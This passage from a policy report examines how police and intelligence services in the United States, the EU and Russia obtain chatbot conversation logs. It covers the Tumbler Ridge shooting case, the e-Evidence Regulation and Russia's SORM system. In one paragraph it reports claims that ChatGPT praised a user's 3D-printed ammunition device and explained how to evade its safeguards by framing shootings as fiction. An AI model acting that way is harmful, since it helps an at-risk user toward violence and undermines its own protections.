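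Most of Anthropic's reports appear to have little to do with what people say to Claude. Hash matching produced 12,614, or about 84%, and a classifier that looks for new abuse images produced another 2,018. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child, the categories most likely to depend on the words of a conversation. The rise from the previous half-year is probably large, but it cannot be measured exactly because the earlier figure of 5,005 counts pieces of content instead of reports.

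Neither total includes referrals over violence. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country. It gave no earlier figure to compare with the 200 referrals it has announced, and did not say how many of them led to charges.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the American law firm Edelson, adds that some of them wanted to. Both sources rely on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's leaders decided not to alert the police. They banned the account but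 concluded that it did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, the company's test for a referral.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) puts the number of injured at 27.

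OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after it learned of the shooting. It found the shooter's second account after her name became public, and reported that to the police too. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's executives to Ottawa and said afterwards that he was disappointed, according to *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026).

On 26 February, O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent Solomon a list of changes the company would make (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked. It would also get better at detecting banned users who return, review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence, and direct people in distress to local services. No statute required OpenAI to keep these promises.

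The letter also said that OpenAI had relaxed its referral criteria "several months ago", and that under the new criteria it would have reported the account it banned in June. If the dates are right, the company probably adopted the new criteria before the killings. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had reviewed earlier bans when the criteria changed. In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

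Victims' families, survivors and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. Their claims, which include negligence, concern both what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar and the failure to warn. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two Mother Jones articles that relied partly on unnamed sources. They reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar 3D-printed "super cute" and had explained how to get round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction.

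On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. She found no specific and compelling reason that outweighed the public's usual right to see court records, and noted that the press had already revealed many of the conversations. She set their release for 8 December, but held back the chats about weapons and explosives while the two sides work out a narrower proposal for sealing them. She refused to remove possible sexual content involving a minor because ChatGPT's replies to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the lawsuits.

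OpenAI had also relied on the SCA, but Corley held that it had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Because OpenAI had to justify the secrecy, her ruling does not establish that the Act excludes chatbots. If a higher court decided that it does, users would lose the Act's protections, and chatbot providers might no longer have to report child abuse material, because that duty applies to the same two kinds of company as the Act.

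### Should providers have to warn someone?

American law already imposes such a duty on some people who hear confidences. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

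*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a law requiring online providers to report clear threats, with an independent group of experts to review difficult cases. This would take the decision whether to report away from executives who may worry about bad publicity. The article concedes that its proposal might not have covered Van Rootselaar, whose chats did not necessarily contain a clear and imminent threat.

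Some referrals seem to have protected people. In 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida who had described plans to rape and kill his ex-girlfriend. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today report, says that federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May. Deputies visited the woman, who had saved many threatening messages from him. The man pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation. According to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026), he had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none.

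In that case the police received only the man's side of the conversation. The lawyer for the Brazilian user, a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, complains of the same omission. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. Without the chatbot's replies, an officer cannot tell whether the user was answering a question, continuing a story or responding to encouragement. OpenAI could easily fix this by sending the whole conversation, though the replies might embarrass the company.

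The main objection to a legal duty to report is that providers know too little. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that the police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the text of her chats. A duty would push companies to report ambiguous cases to protect themselves, and the police would have to investigate them all. But the same facts also support a duty, because a tip that looked weak to OpenAI might have alarmed an officer who knew about the guns. It is unknown whether the police would have acted on it.

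### How many reports would be wrong?

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate system would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has one billion monthly users, 100 of whom reveal in their chats that they are planning an attack. The software flags 90% of these planners and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then report 90% of the flagged planners and 0.1% of the other flagged users. These figures are assumptions, because no provider publishes its error rates.

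| Stage | Planning an attack | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 999,999,900 |
| Flagged by software | 90 | About 1,000,000 |
| Reported to police | 81 | About 1,000 |

The police would receive about 1,081 reports, of which roughly one in 13 would concern a real planner. Another 19 planners would escape notice. If the reviewers wrongly passed on 1% of the harmless cases instead of 0.1%, the police would receive about 10,000 false reports, and one report in 124 would concern a real planner. At five minutes per flag, the review would need about 520 people working full time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up.

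If only one report in 13 is correct, reporting might still be worthwhile when officers can check the other 12 discreetly and the attack would have killed several people, but it would not be if each report sent armed officers to someone's door. OpenAI has raised the danger of police visiting people who may have broken no law, and *Closing the Reporting Gap* acknowledges that a frightened person's reaction can turn such a visit violent. The danger is greatest for people in a mental health crisis, who make up roughly a fifth of the people American police have shot dead, according to the Washington Post's count.

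The duty to report would cover far more people if it extended to suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. With 800 million users, that was 1.2 million people a week. No police force could visit them all, and many might stop talking to the chatbot about suicide if they expected a visit.

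A duty to report only threats that a trained person has read and judged serious therefore seems easier to defend than a broader one. It would also need published error rates, because OpenAI's two examples of successful referrals don't show how the other cases turned out.

### When a provider acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so a company that reads its users' chats for its own reasons does not need a warrant. If it gives the police what it found, they can generally look at the same material without a warrant, because the company has already searched it. They still need one to search further, for example in the rest of the account.

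A company loses this freedom if it acts as an agent of the state. To decide whether it did, courts consider how far the government encouraged or took part in the search and whether the company was pursuing its own aims. Federal appeals courts have generally held that providers who scan for child abuse images are not agents, because they choose to scan and have business reasons for doing so, even though they must report what they find. In 2016, however, an appeals court held in an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch that NCMEC itself was a government body or agent when it opened a user's email.

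Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant to open a reported file. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states held that an officer needed a warrant to view images Google had reported based only on hash matches, because no Google employee had viewed them. Other appeals courts have disagreed. The dispute could affect many of Anthropic's 12,614 reports from hash matching, if nobody at the company looked at the files first.

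A law requiring providers to report threats they happened to find would resemble the child abuse statute and would probably survive a constitutional challenge. A law requiring them to search every conversation for threats would be much more vulnerable, because companies would be searching on the government's orders and defendants could ask courts to exclude the evidence. Informal government pressure to search might have the same effect. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, even where federal rules authorised the tests without requiring them, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results.

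Solomon's meeting with OpenAI would not make the company's monitoring a government search in an American trial, since the Fourth Amendment does not restrict Canadian ministers. Similar pressure from Washington could, particularly if officials told a company what to look for. Congress cannot avoid the problem simply by leaving monitoring voluntary, because a company that had to report only what it knew, and risked a lawsuit whenever it misjudged a case, would be safest reading fewer conversations.

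## What can authorities in the European Union demand?

A judge in one EU country can now order a company's office in another to hand over a user's data, usually within ten days. These orders, called European Production Orders, were created by the e-Evidence Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543*, 2023), which has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. Before that, foreign police who wanted data from a company in Ireland, where many American technology firms have their European headquarters, usually had to go through the Irish government. Such requests took ten months on average, according to Morgan and Guard's *Ireland's new law to implement the EU e-Evidence Package comes into force* (2026). The Regulation probably covers the main chatbots, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

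### An order for one chat log

Suppose the nurse lives and works in Kehl, Germany. A newspaper has published the memo, and a German prosecutor wants her conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI serves European users through a company in Dublin, so the order would probably go there. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225* reproduces the articles the prosecutor would have to follow.

| Data | In the nurse's log | Who must issue or approve the order | For which offences |
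|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data, and IP addresses sought only to identify a user | Name, email address, payment details | A prosecutor or a judge | Any |
| Other traffic data | Session times, device location | A judge | Maximum sentence of at least three years, or a listed offence |
| Content data | Prompts, the photograph of the memo, replies | A judge | Maximum sentence of at least three years, or a listed offence |

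In an emergency, police can demand subscriber data before getting approval, as long as they get it within 48 hours, but they always need a judge's approval to demand content. The Regulation protects the times of the nurse's sessions as strongly as her prompts, unless the prosecutor wants the times only to identify her. American police can get those times with a subpoena.

The three-year threshold refers to the maximum sentence for the offence, not the sentence the suspect is likely to receive. In Germany, someone who betrays a patient's confidence usually faces up to one year in prison, so a judge could not order disclosure of the nurse's chats for that offence. Disclosing a trade secret carries up to three years, so the case would meet the threshold if a prosecutor regarded the memo as a trade secret, although German law exempts many whistleblowers. Ordinary theft carries up to five years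 in Germany and would also qualify, although the lawmakers say that the threshold limits these orders to "more serious offences".

Terrorism offences don't have to meet the threshold. Nor do payment fraud, child sexual abuse and attacks on computer systems, if the offender used a computer system for at least part of the crime. Authorities can also seek content to find someone who was sentenced to at least four months for a qualifying offence and has fled.

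The judge must also find the order necessary and proportionate, and German law must allow a similar order in a purely domestic case. The crime must already have happened. The order covers only data that OpenAI has stored when it receives the order, so the prosecutor could not use it to follow the nurse's future chats. Providers must hand over encrypted data but do not have to decrypt it, so an order would reveal little from chat histories that only the user can decrypt.

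It is unclear how these rules apply to a reverse prompt search. An order normally has to name the user or give a unique identifier such as a login, but it can omit both if its only purpose is to identify the user. A prosecutor might therefore argue that she can ask who typed a particular sentence without going to a judge. But OpenAI would have to search the contents of many people's chats to answer, and the Regulation requires a judge for content because content is more sensitive. A request for everyone who had asked about a topic would also be hard to justify as proportionate.

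### From certificate to fine

OpenAI would receive a certificate instead of the order itself. The certificate would name the user, the data and the law she may have broken, but omit the summary of the case and the reasons why the order is proportionate. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026), in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*, warn that providers may therefore be unable to detect flaws in an order. OpenAI would have to preserve the data immediately and send it within ten days, or within eight hours if someone's life or safety was in imminent danger.

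The Irish authorities might never hear about the order. A judge who demands content or traffic data must normally notify the country where the provider has its designated office. She can skip this step if she has reason to believe that the crime took place in her own country and that the user lives there, as the nurse does.

If the nurse lived in Strasbourg and commuted to Kehl, the judge would have to notify Ireland. OpenAI would then have to hold back the data until the Irish authority approved the order or its ten days to object ran out. In an emergency, OpenAI would send the data within eight hours, without waiting. If the Irish authority objected within 96 hours, the German police might have to delete what they had received.

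Ireland could refuse if its own law on legal privilege or press freedom protected the data, or if someone had already stood trial for the same acts. It could also refuse if the conduct was not a crime in Ireland, unless the offence was on a list of serious offences exempt from this requirement. In exceptional cases, it could object that the order would clearly violate a fundamental right. France would receive no notice, even though the nurse lived there. A French rule protecting her contact with a journalist would not by itself give Ireland a reason to refuse.

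OpenAI could tell the judge that the certificate contained obvious errors, or that it did not have the data. It could also object that American law forbids the disclosure. Judge-Raza (2026) points out in *EU e-Evidence* that a valid European order does not settle whether American law allows it. If OpenAI ignored the order, the judge could ask Ireland to enforce it. The Irish authority would have five working days to decide whether to recognise the order, and OpenAI could face a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. Morgan and Guard explain that in Ireland an independent adjudication officer or panel would decide on the fine.

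The German authorities must tell the nurse that they have obtained her data, although they can delay or withhold the notice, for example to protect the investigation. Once notified, she could challenge the order in a German court.

### An uneven start

Each member state also had until February 2026 to pass a law on how providers designate an office to receive orders. In March, the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* listed 22 countries that had not reported doing so in full.

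A week before the Regulation took effect, eleven countries had adopted their laws and six had published drafts, according to Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching*. The other ten, including France, had shown no public progress. Portugal published its law two days after the start date and gave providers six months to appoint someone to receive orders, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026).

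Ireland's law is in force. It matters most for chatbots because OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their European headquarters in Ireland. Providers there expect to handle more than 300,000 orders a year in total. Irish police cannot yet send such orders abroad because that requires a separate law.

By early December, authorities in countries including Germany, Finland, Italy, Slovakia and Sweden could issue orders, according to Morgan, Guard and Rexin in *e-Evidence Orders are coming, what can your organisation do to prepare?* They can send these orders only to a provider's office in a country that has adopted its own law. The Netherlands had not adopted one when the Regulation took effect, but Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* warned Dutch providers that foreign authorities might send them orders anyway.

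Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) reported that authorities had started sending requests by September. There appears to be no public record yet of an order for a chatbot conversation.

### Is a chatbot covered?

The Regulation covers telephone, email and messaging services. It also covers other online services if they let users communicate with each other, or if they store or process data on users' behalf and "the storage of data is a defining component" of the service.

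Law firms describe the second test differently. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots and cloud services among the services covered, because storing or processing users' data is a defining part of what they do. The legal text is narrower and requires storage itself to be a defining part. Reed Smith's *Understanding the scope of the e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* stresses that processing alone is not enough, and that a service does not pass the first test merely because its users can talk to the provider.

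The Regulation's preamble excludes services whose users communicate "only with the service provider", and a private conversation with ChatGPT fits that description. But the same passage says that the Regulation covers cloud services, and the users of a private cloud drive don't communicate with each other either. The exclusion therefore makes sense only for services that also fail the storage test.

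ChatGPT probably passes this test, because OpenAI keeps the nurse's chats and files until she deletes them, and Memory and the always-on agents rely on stored information. The counterargument is that someone who asks for a recipe wants an answer, and can get one in a Temporary Chat. The preamble also excludes online accountants, who keep their clients' papers, because storage is not the essence of their work. But the comparison with accountants fits a shop's customer-service bot or a zero-retention API much better than it fits a chatbot that becomes more useful as it remembers more.

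OpenAI may also have met the first test in November 2025, when it introduced group chats in which several people talk to each other and to ChatGPT. Reed Smith notes that a secondary messaging feature is enough to meet it. But authorities may request only data that belongs to a covered service, so OpenAI could argue that they still cannot request the nurse's private chats.

No authority tells a provider in advance that the Regulation applies to it. Salgado and colleagues write that a company may first find out when it receives an order or a warning. It could then refuse to comply and argue during enforcement that its service is not covered. If a chatbot company won that argument, police would have to use their national powers against providers in their own country, or go back to the slower requests between governments.

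### ChatGPT as a search engine

In 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The category covers search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function.

The designation means that ChatGPT must follow the Act's strictest rules, at least when it searches the web. OpenAI must assess the risks the service creates for society, including risks to privacy, and submit to independent audits. It must also give approved researchers access to data for studying those risks. The Commission can demand information to check whether OpenAI is complying, but the designation gives the police no new right to read anyone's chats. The Act sets minimum standards for official orders to disclose information about users, but the power to issue those orders has to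 come from another law.

The designation also doesn't decide whether saved chats make ChatGPT a hosting service, which would make it subject to the Act's duty to report threats to life. The e-Evidence Regulation uses a separate test. A search engine with 100 million users could still fall outside the regulation if it stored nothing for them.

ChatGPT is probably not an electronic communications service, because EU telecoms law reserves that category for services, such as email, that connect people with each other. The EU's special rules on the confidentiality of communications mainly bind such services, so ordinary chatbot logs mostly fall under the general data-protection rules. A conversation with Meta AI inside WhatsApp is harder to classify, because WhatsApp itself is clearly a communications service.

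### Limits on keeping and reading data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for, so a provider cannot keep everyone's chats merely because the police might want them one day. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a private company generally cannot justify processing its users' data by an interest in helping the police, because that interest is unrelated to its business. A company can keep data when a law requires it to, but the Court has restricted what such laws can require.

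In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that had made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and connections for six months to two years. In 2016 it held that member states could not pass their own laws requiring such blanket retention to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it applied similar limits to hosting services under the GDPR.

The Court has allowed exceptions. A state that faces a genuine and serious threat to national security can order general retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body. To fight serious crime, it can order companies to keep data about particular groups or places. In 2024 the Court also accepted general retention of IP addresses to investigate ordinary offences, provided that companies store them separately from data that would reveal details of people's private lives.

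All of this concerns records about communications rather than their content. In 2015 the Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. A law that made OpenAI keep every European's prompts for the police would therefore almost certainly be struck down. The rulings don't stop OpenAI from keeping chats for its users, and the police can request those chats in individual cases.

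The Court has also restricted police access to stored data. In a 2021 case from Estonia, it held that police need approval from a court or an independent body before they obtain detailed phone records, and that a prosecutor who leads the investigation is not independent enough to give it. In 2024, in a case about stolen mobile phones, it considered an Italian law that let investigators get phone records for any offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Court accepted the threshold but said that judges must be able to refuse access if the offence is clearly not serious. The e-Evidence Regulation also uses a three-year threshold, so the same principle would help someone whose chats a prosecutor wanted over a minor theft.

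Later in 2024 the Court set a different rule for seized phones. Police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent body to search one, but the crime need not be serious. The case involved Austrian police who had tried to unlock a man's phone after finding cannabis in a parcel addressed to him.

Once the police have a log, they must also follow an EU directive on police use of personal data. It allows them to process information about someone's health, sex life or political opinions only when strictly necessary. A long chat history will often contain all three, so an order for a few relevant days is much easier to defend than one for the whole account.

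### What the Commission wants to change

In June 2025 the Commission published a plan for giving police better access to data. The Commission promised to assess whether the EU needs new data retention rules, to improve the interception of communications across borders, and to produce a technology roadmap on encryption. The roadmap is meant to look for ways of reaching encrypted data without weakening cybersecurity, though many security researchers doubt that such ways exist.

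The 2025 plan does not single out chatbots as services that would have to keep data. It discusses AI mainly as a tool for helping investigators search large amounts of evidence. But an expert group that advised the Commission wanted retention rules to apply well beyond traditional telecoms companies. A law that broad could cover chatbot providers without naming them, depending on how it defines a provider.

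Rules for internet providers could also affect chatbot users. In December 2025, Germany's justice ministry proposed that providers record which IP addresses they assign to customers and keep those records for three months. OpenAI may know only that an anonymous chat came from a certain IP address at 11:10. The police could use the provider's records to connect that address to a household.

### Intelligence services in France and Germany

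The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so there is no equivalent of the European Production Order for intelligence services. Each country decides what its own services can collect. For example, if a service suspects that a technician at an aircraft manufacturer is selling designs to a foreign state and using a chatbot to translate his messages to the buyer, national law determines whether the service can collect his conversation logs.

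In France, the domestic intelligence service would need the prime minister's permission for surveillance under a 2015 law. A commission of judges, members of parliament and a technical expert first gives an opinion. If the prime minister wants to go ahead despite a negative opinion, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, must rule within 24 hours, and the service normally has to wait for the ruling. The law allows surveillance to protect France's major economic and scientific interests as well as to prevent terrorism, so the service does not always have to suspect a crime.

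With permission, French agents can obtain connection data from companies and intercept communications. If other lawful methods would not work, they can also hack the technician's computer and copy what is stored on it, which might include months of saved chats. It is less clear whether they could order Mistral, a French company that runs its own chatbot, to hand over his chat history, because the interception rules concern correspondence and messages to a chatbot may not count as that.

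Germany's domestic service has to meet a stricter test. It needs concrete indications that the technician is planning, is committing or has committed a listed serious offence, such as treason. The interior ministry orders the surveillance, and the G10 Commission, an independent body whose refusal is binding, must approve it before it starts, except in urgent cases.

Since 2021 the German service has been able to install spyware on a suspect's device to read his communications. It can copy only stored messages sent or received on or after the date of the order, so it could not use this power to collect older chats. It must also delete anything that belongs to the core of his private life, which might include a chatbot conversation about his marriage. German law generally requires the service to tell him about the surveillance after it ends, unless telling him would defeat the purpose of the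 surveillance. In France he would have to file a complaint based only on a suspicion that he had been watched, and if the Conseil d'État found nothing illegal, it would not tell him whether anyone had watched him.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has also restricted the country's foreign intelligence agency. In 2020 it held that the constitution's protection of private communications extends to foreigners abroad. Parliament responded by creating a council of former senior judges and prosecutors to check the agency's surveillance. In 2024 the court found fault with a law that let the agency scan international communications for cyberattacks, and gave parliament until the end of 2026 to fix it.

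The Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU law applies whenever a state makes a company keep or hand over data, even for national security. In 2021, France's Conseil d'État accepted that the government could still require general retention of connection data, as long as it regularly reassessed the threat to national security. The government has repeatedly renewed the requirement for a year at a time.

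EU law generally does not apply if an intelligence service collects the data itself, for example by tapping a cable or hacking a laptop. A person targeted this way would have to rely on their country's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. In a 2021 case against Sweden, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but it required independent approval at the start, supervision throughout and an effective review afterwards. It found that Sweden's system did not meet the Convention's requirements, partly because of weak safeguards for sharing data with foreign intelligence services. In 2024 it ruled against Poland, whose law gave people no effective way to challenge secret surveillance they suspected but could not prove.

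## What can Russian security services obtain?

Russian law lets the security services take conversations through their own connection to a provider. The law probably covers the country's two best-known chatbots, Alice from the technology company Yandex and GigaChat from the state-owned bank Sber. It is much less clear how much the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic security agency, receives, because Yandex has repeatedly paid fines instead of giving the agency the access it demanded.

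### How SORM works

SORM, the system behind this access, grew up in telephone networks. The most detailed public account of it comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), in which a magazine editor from St Petersburg complained that equipment at three mobile operators let the FSB listen to anyone's calls. Under the rules the judges examined, tapping a phone worked like this:

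1. The operator installs interception equipment that meets the government's technical requirements, and pays for it.
2. The equipment connects to a remote terminal that the security service controls. The operator supplies a password, and the terminal then changes it to keep everyone else out.
3. An officer asks a judge for permission to intercept someone's communications. The judge must give reasons, and the permission normally lasts no more than six months.
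4. The agency keeps the judge's order and doesn't have to show it to the operator. In 2008 officials from the FSB and the interior ministry told Moscow's city council that these orders were classified.
5. The officer sends a command from the terminal, and interception must be able to start within 30 seconds. The officer can take everything, or only data such as numbers, times and locations.
6. The equipment keeps no record of whom the officer chose or what it sent.

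In an urgent case, the officer can start before a judge approves, but must tell a judge within 24 hours and stop after 48 hours if the judge still has not approved.

Russian law requires a court order for interception. In 2003 the Constitutional Court held that the authorities need one even for records of a subscriber's calls, which American investigators can often get with a subpoena. The Kyiv Independent's *Few thought Russia could build a surveillance state* describes companies handing over data "even without a court order", which overstates what the law allows but may describe what happens in practice. The interception equipment works the same way whether or not a judge has approved its use. OpenAI's staff can read a warrant and object if it is defective, but a Russian operator need never see one. An inspector looking for illegal interceptions would also find no log to check.

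The judges seem to have done little to screen officers' requests. Notes from Russian district courts, which the editor submitted as evidence, indicated that officers often attached no supporting material and that judges never asked for any. Some orders named no person or telephone number and allowed officers to intercept all calls in the area where a crime had happened.

### The register of online services

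Since 2014 Russia has placed similar duties on online companies classed as organisers of information dissemination. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, keeps a register of them. The definition, as summarised in the European Court of Human Rights' *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), covers anyone who runs a system or program for "receiving, transmitting, delivering and/or processing electronic communications on the Internet". A Russian law firm's page, *Inclusion of companies on the register of information distribution organisers*, warns banks, airlines, clinics and online shops that they could be added to the register if customers can write to their website's support staff.

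Most of the duties come from a package of laws of July 2016, known as the Yarovaya laws after Irina Yarovaya, one of the members of parliament who proposed them. As the judges in *Podchasov* described the rules, a company on the register must:

- store the contents of users' messages in Russia for six months, and the data about those messages for a year;
- give both to the police and security services in the circumstances that the law specifies;
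- supply whatever the FSB needs to decrypt messages, within ten days of a request;
- install equipment that the FSB's control centre can reach and administer remotely at any hour.

Telephone companies had to keep data about communications longer, for three years, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law.

Sources disagree about how long online services must now keep data. *Total surveillance*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, cites a Ukrainian government centre as saying that since 1 January 2026 these services have had to keep all text, audio and video messages for three years, even if the user deletes them. But in October, *РКН внес Apple и Microsoft в реестр организаторов распространения информации* (2026), from the leading Russian business daily Коммерсантъ, still gave six months for data on messages and calls. Six months is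 the safer figure for content. The two accounts would be consistent if the January change lengthened only the period for data about messages, to match the rule for telephone companies.

If the nurse confided in a registered Russian chatbot and deleted the conversation that evening, the company would have to keep its copy for six months even under the shorter period, whereas OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days.

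Officers can also request communications data from the company in writing. Under a 2020 decree, the company must answer within 30 days, or three if the matter is urgent. The request must include an identifier such as a telephone number or an email address, so this method suits investigators who already have a suspect. The remote equipment, however, must be able to search stored messages as well as deliver them. If officers can search by wording, the FSB could run a reverse prompt search from its own terminal, and the company would have no chance to object that the search was too broad.

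The government considered, and has reportedly dropped, a storage duty that would have covered far more services than those on the register. In July, CNews' *Все для борьбы с мошенниками* (2026) reported that the digital ministry's draft anti-fraud package would require every website and app to store user data for three years for law enforcement. In August, Алешин's *«Известия»: сайтам не придется хранить данные о регистрации пользователей 3 года* (2026) reported that a new version had dropped the duty, which concerned registrations and logins linked to a phone number. The ministry has since published the package. Security specialists consider parts of it ineffective or impossible to carry out, according to ComNews' *Минцифры опубликовало проект третьего пакета мер противодействия мошенникам* (2026).

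### Do the rules cover Alice and GigaChat?

The statute's wording fits a chatbot well, since a typed question is an electronic communication that Yandex or Sber receives and processes. If a passenger's note to an airline's support desk is enough for the law to apply, a question to a chatbot should be too, although the word "dissemination" could be read as limiting the law to services that carry messages between people.

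On 10 June 2025 a Moscow judge also fined Yandex 10,000 roubles, about $124, for refusing to give the FSB round-the-clock remote access to data from its smart-home system, which people control by talking to Alice. Meduza's *Always listening* (2025) calls it the first case of its kind. The FSB and the judge therefore treated at least this Alice service as subject to the access rules. According to www1.ru (2025), the FSB wanted user identifiers, registration and login details, and changes to linked phone numbers and email addresses. This data would identify a user but does not include what she said to Alice.

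Evgeny Smirnov, a lawyer with the human rights group First Department, suggested that the FSB might use such access to listen to people at home and to reach their other devices. The reported details of the ruling do not show that the FSB asked for this. Yandex's developers say that its speakers send only commands addressed to the assistant, and 2019 tests by Roskomsvoboda, an internet freedom group, supported this claim. If so, a family's dinner conversation would stay off Yandex's servers, but the nurse's question to Alice would still be sent, because it is addressed to the assistant.

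GigaChat is built into Max, Russia's new national messaging app, according to Meduza's *‘Commitment to providing facts without bias’* (2025). A messaging app is the clearest example of an organiser of information dissemination, so the storage duty almost certainly covers conversations with GigaChat inside Max. The argument that the duty also covers GigaChat's own website and app rests on the wording of the statute. It is unclear whether Roskomnadzor's register lists GigaChat, or lists Alice separately from Yandex's other services.

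At the end of 2025, Russia had no general AI statute with logging rules for chatbots, so what the security services could obtain depended on these older laws. A later AI law could settle the question by naming chatbots directly.

### What Yandex has refused and what it has supplied

The dispute over Alice followed years of similar ones. In 2019 the FSB demanded keys to decrypt the data of Yandex's email and file-storage users. Yandex replied that it could comply with the law without handing them over. A court fined it 400,000 roubles in 2022 for failing to give the FSB user data, and 2 million roubles (about $24,000) the following year. Yandex argued that Western sanctions had stopped it from buying the foreign equipment it needed, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fines Tech Giant Yandex 2M Rubles* (2023). Other fines concerned its geolocation service and private chats, according to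 The Moscow Times' *FSB Seeks 24/7 Access to Yandex Smart Home System* (2025), which cites a Telegram channel that covers the telecoms industry.

The motive may simply be cost. Sources told the newspaper Vedomosti that the fines were small next to the price of the equipment, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian tech giant fined for refusing to grant FSB round-the-clock access* (2025). If so, a much larger fine could end the company's resistance, and users have little reason to rely on it. Alice had more than 64 million users by October 2024, so any connection the FSB obtained would be valuable.

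A company that refuses a permanent connection may still answer individual requests. In its first transparency report, Yandex said it received 15,376 government requests for user data in the first half of 2020 and refused about 16%. The figures cover all its services and date from before Alice became a modern chatbot, so they show only that Yandex routinely supplied data. They also couldn't include data officers took through their own connection. If the FSB got the access it wants, the published number of requests might fall while the agency read more conversations.

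Since September 2023, Russian rules have entitled the FSB to direct, round-the-clock access to the order databases of taxi services, including Yandex's. These records could help it interpret a chat log. If the nurse asked Alice whether to contact a journalist and took a taxi to a newspaper's office the next morning, officers could link the question to the trip.

### From a record to a punishment

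Looking something up can itself be an offence in Russia. Since 1 September 2025, people who deliberately search for and open material they know to be extremist have faced fines of up to 5,000 roubles. In one of the first cases, a court in the Urals fined a 20-year-old man 3,000 roubles for looking up Ukraine's Azov brigade and a unit of Russians who fight for Ukraine.

Asking a chatbot about a banned group is probably not enough to break this law, because the user must also open the material. The risk would be greater with a chatbot that searches the web and displays the results. A chatbot can also suggest forbidden sources that the user didn't ask for. In August 2025 GigaChat was recommending Meduza and other outlets that the authorities had labelled "foreign agents" or "undesirable", until its developers apparently corrected it. A log from that month could link a user to one of these outlets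 merely because the chatbot had suggested it.

On paper, the FSB cannot intercept messages merely to enforce this fine. The law on covert investigations allows interception for crimes that carry a maximum sentence of more than three years, or in some cases exactly three. But it also allows interception, even without a suspected crime, when officers have information about a threat to Russia's "national, military, economic or ecological security". A judge who asked for no evidence would be unlikely to notice if an officer cited such a threat to get around the sentencing threshold.

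No well-documented Russian prosecution appears to have relied on conversations from a chatbot company. Such a prosecution could easily escape notice, because Russian law does not require the authorities to notify people whose communications they intercept. Most people would find out only if prosecutors used the material against them.

### Foreign chatbots

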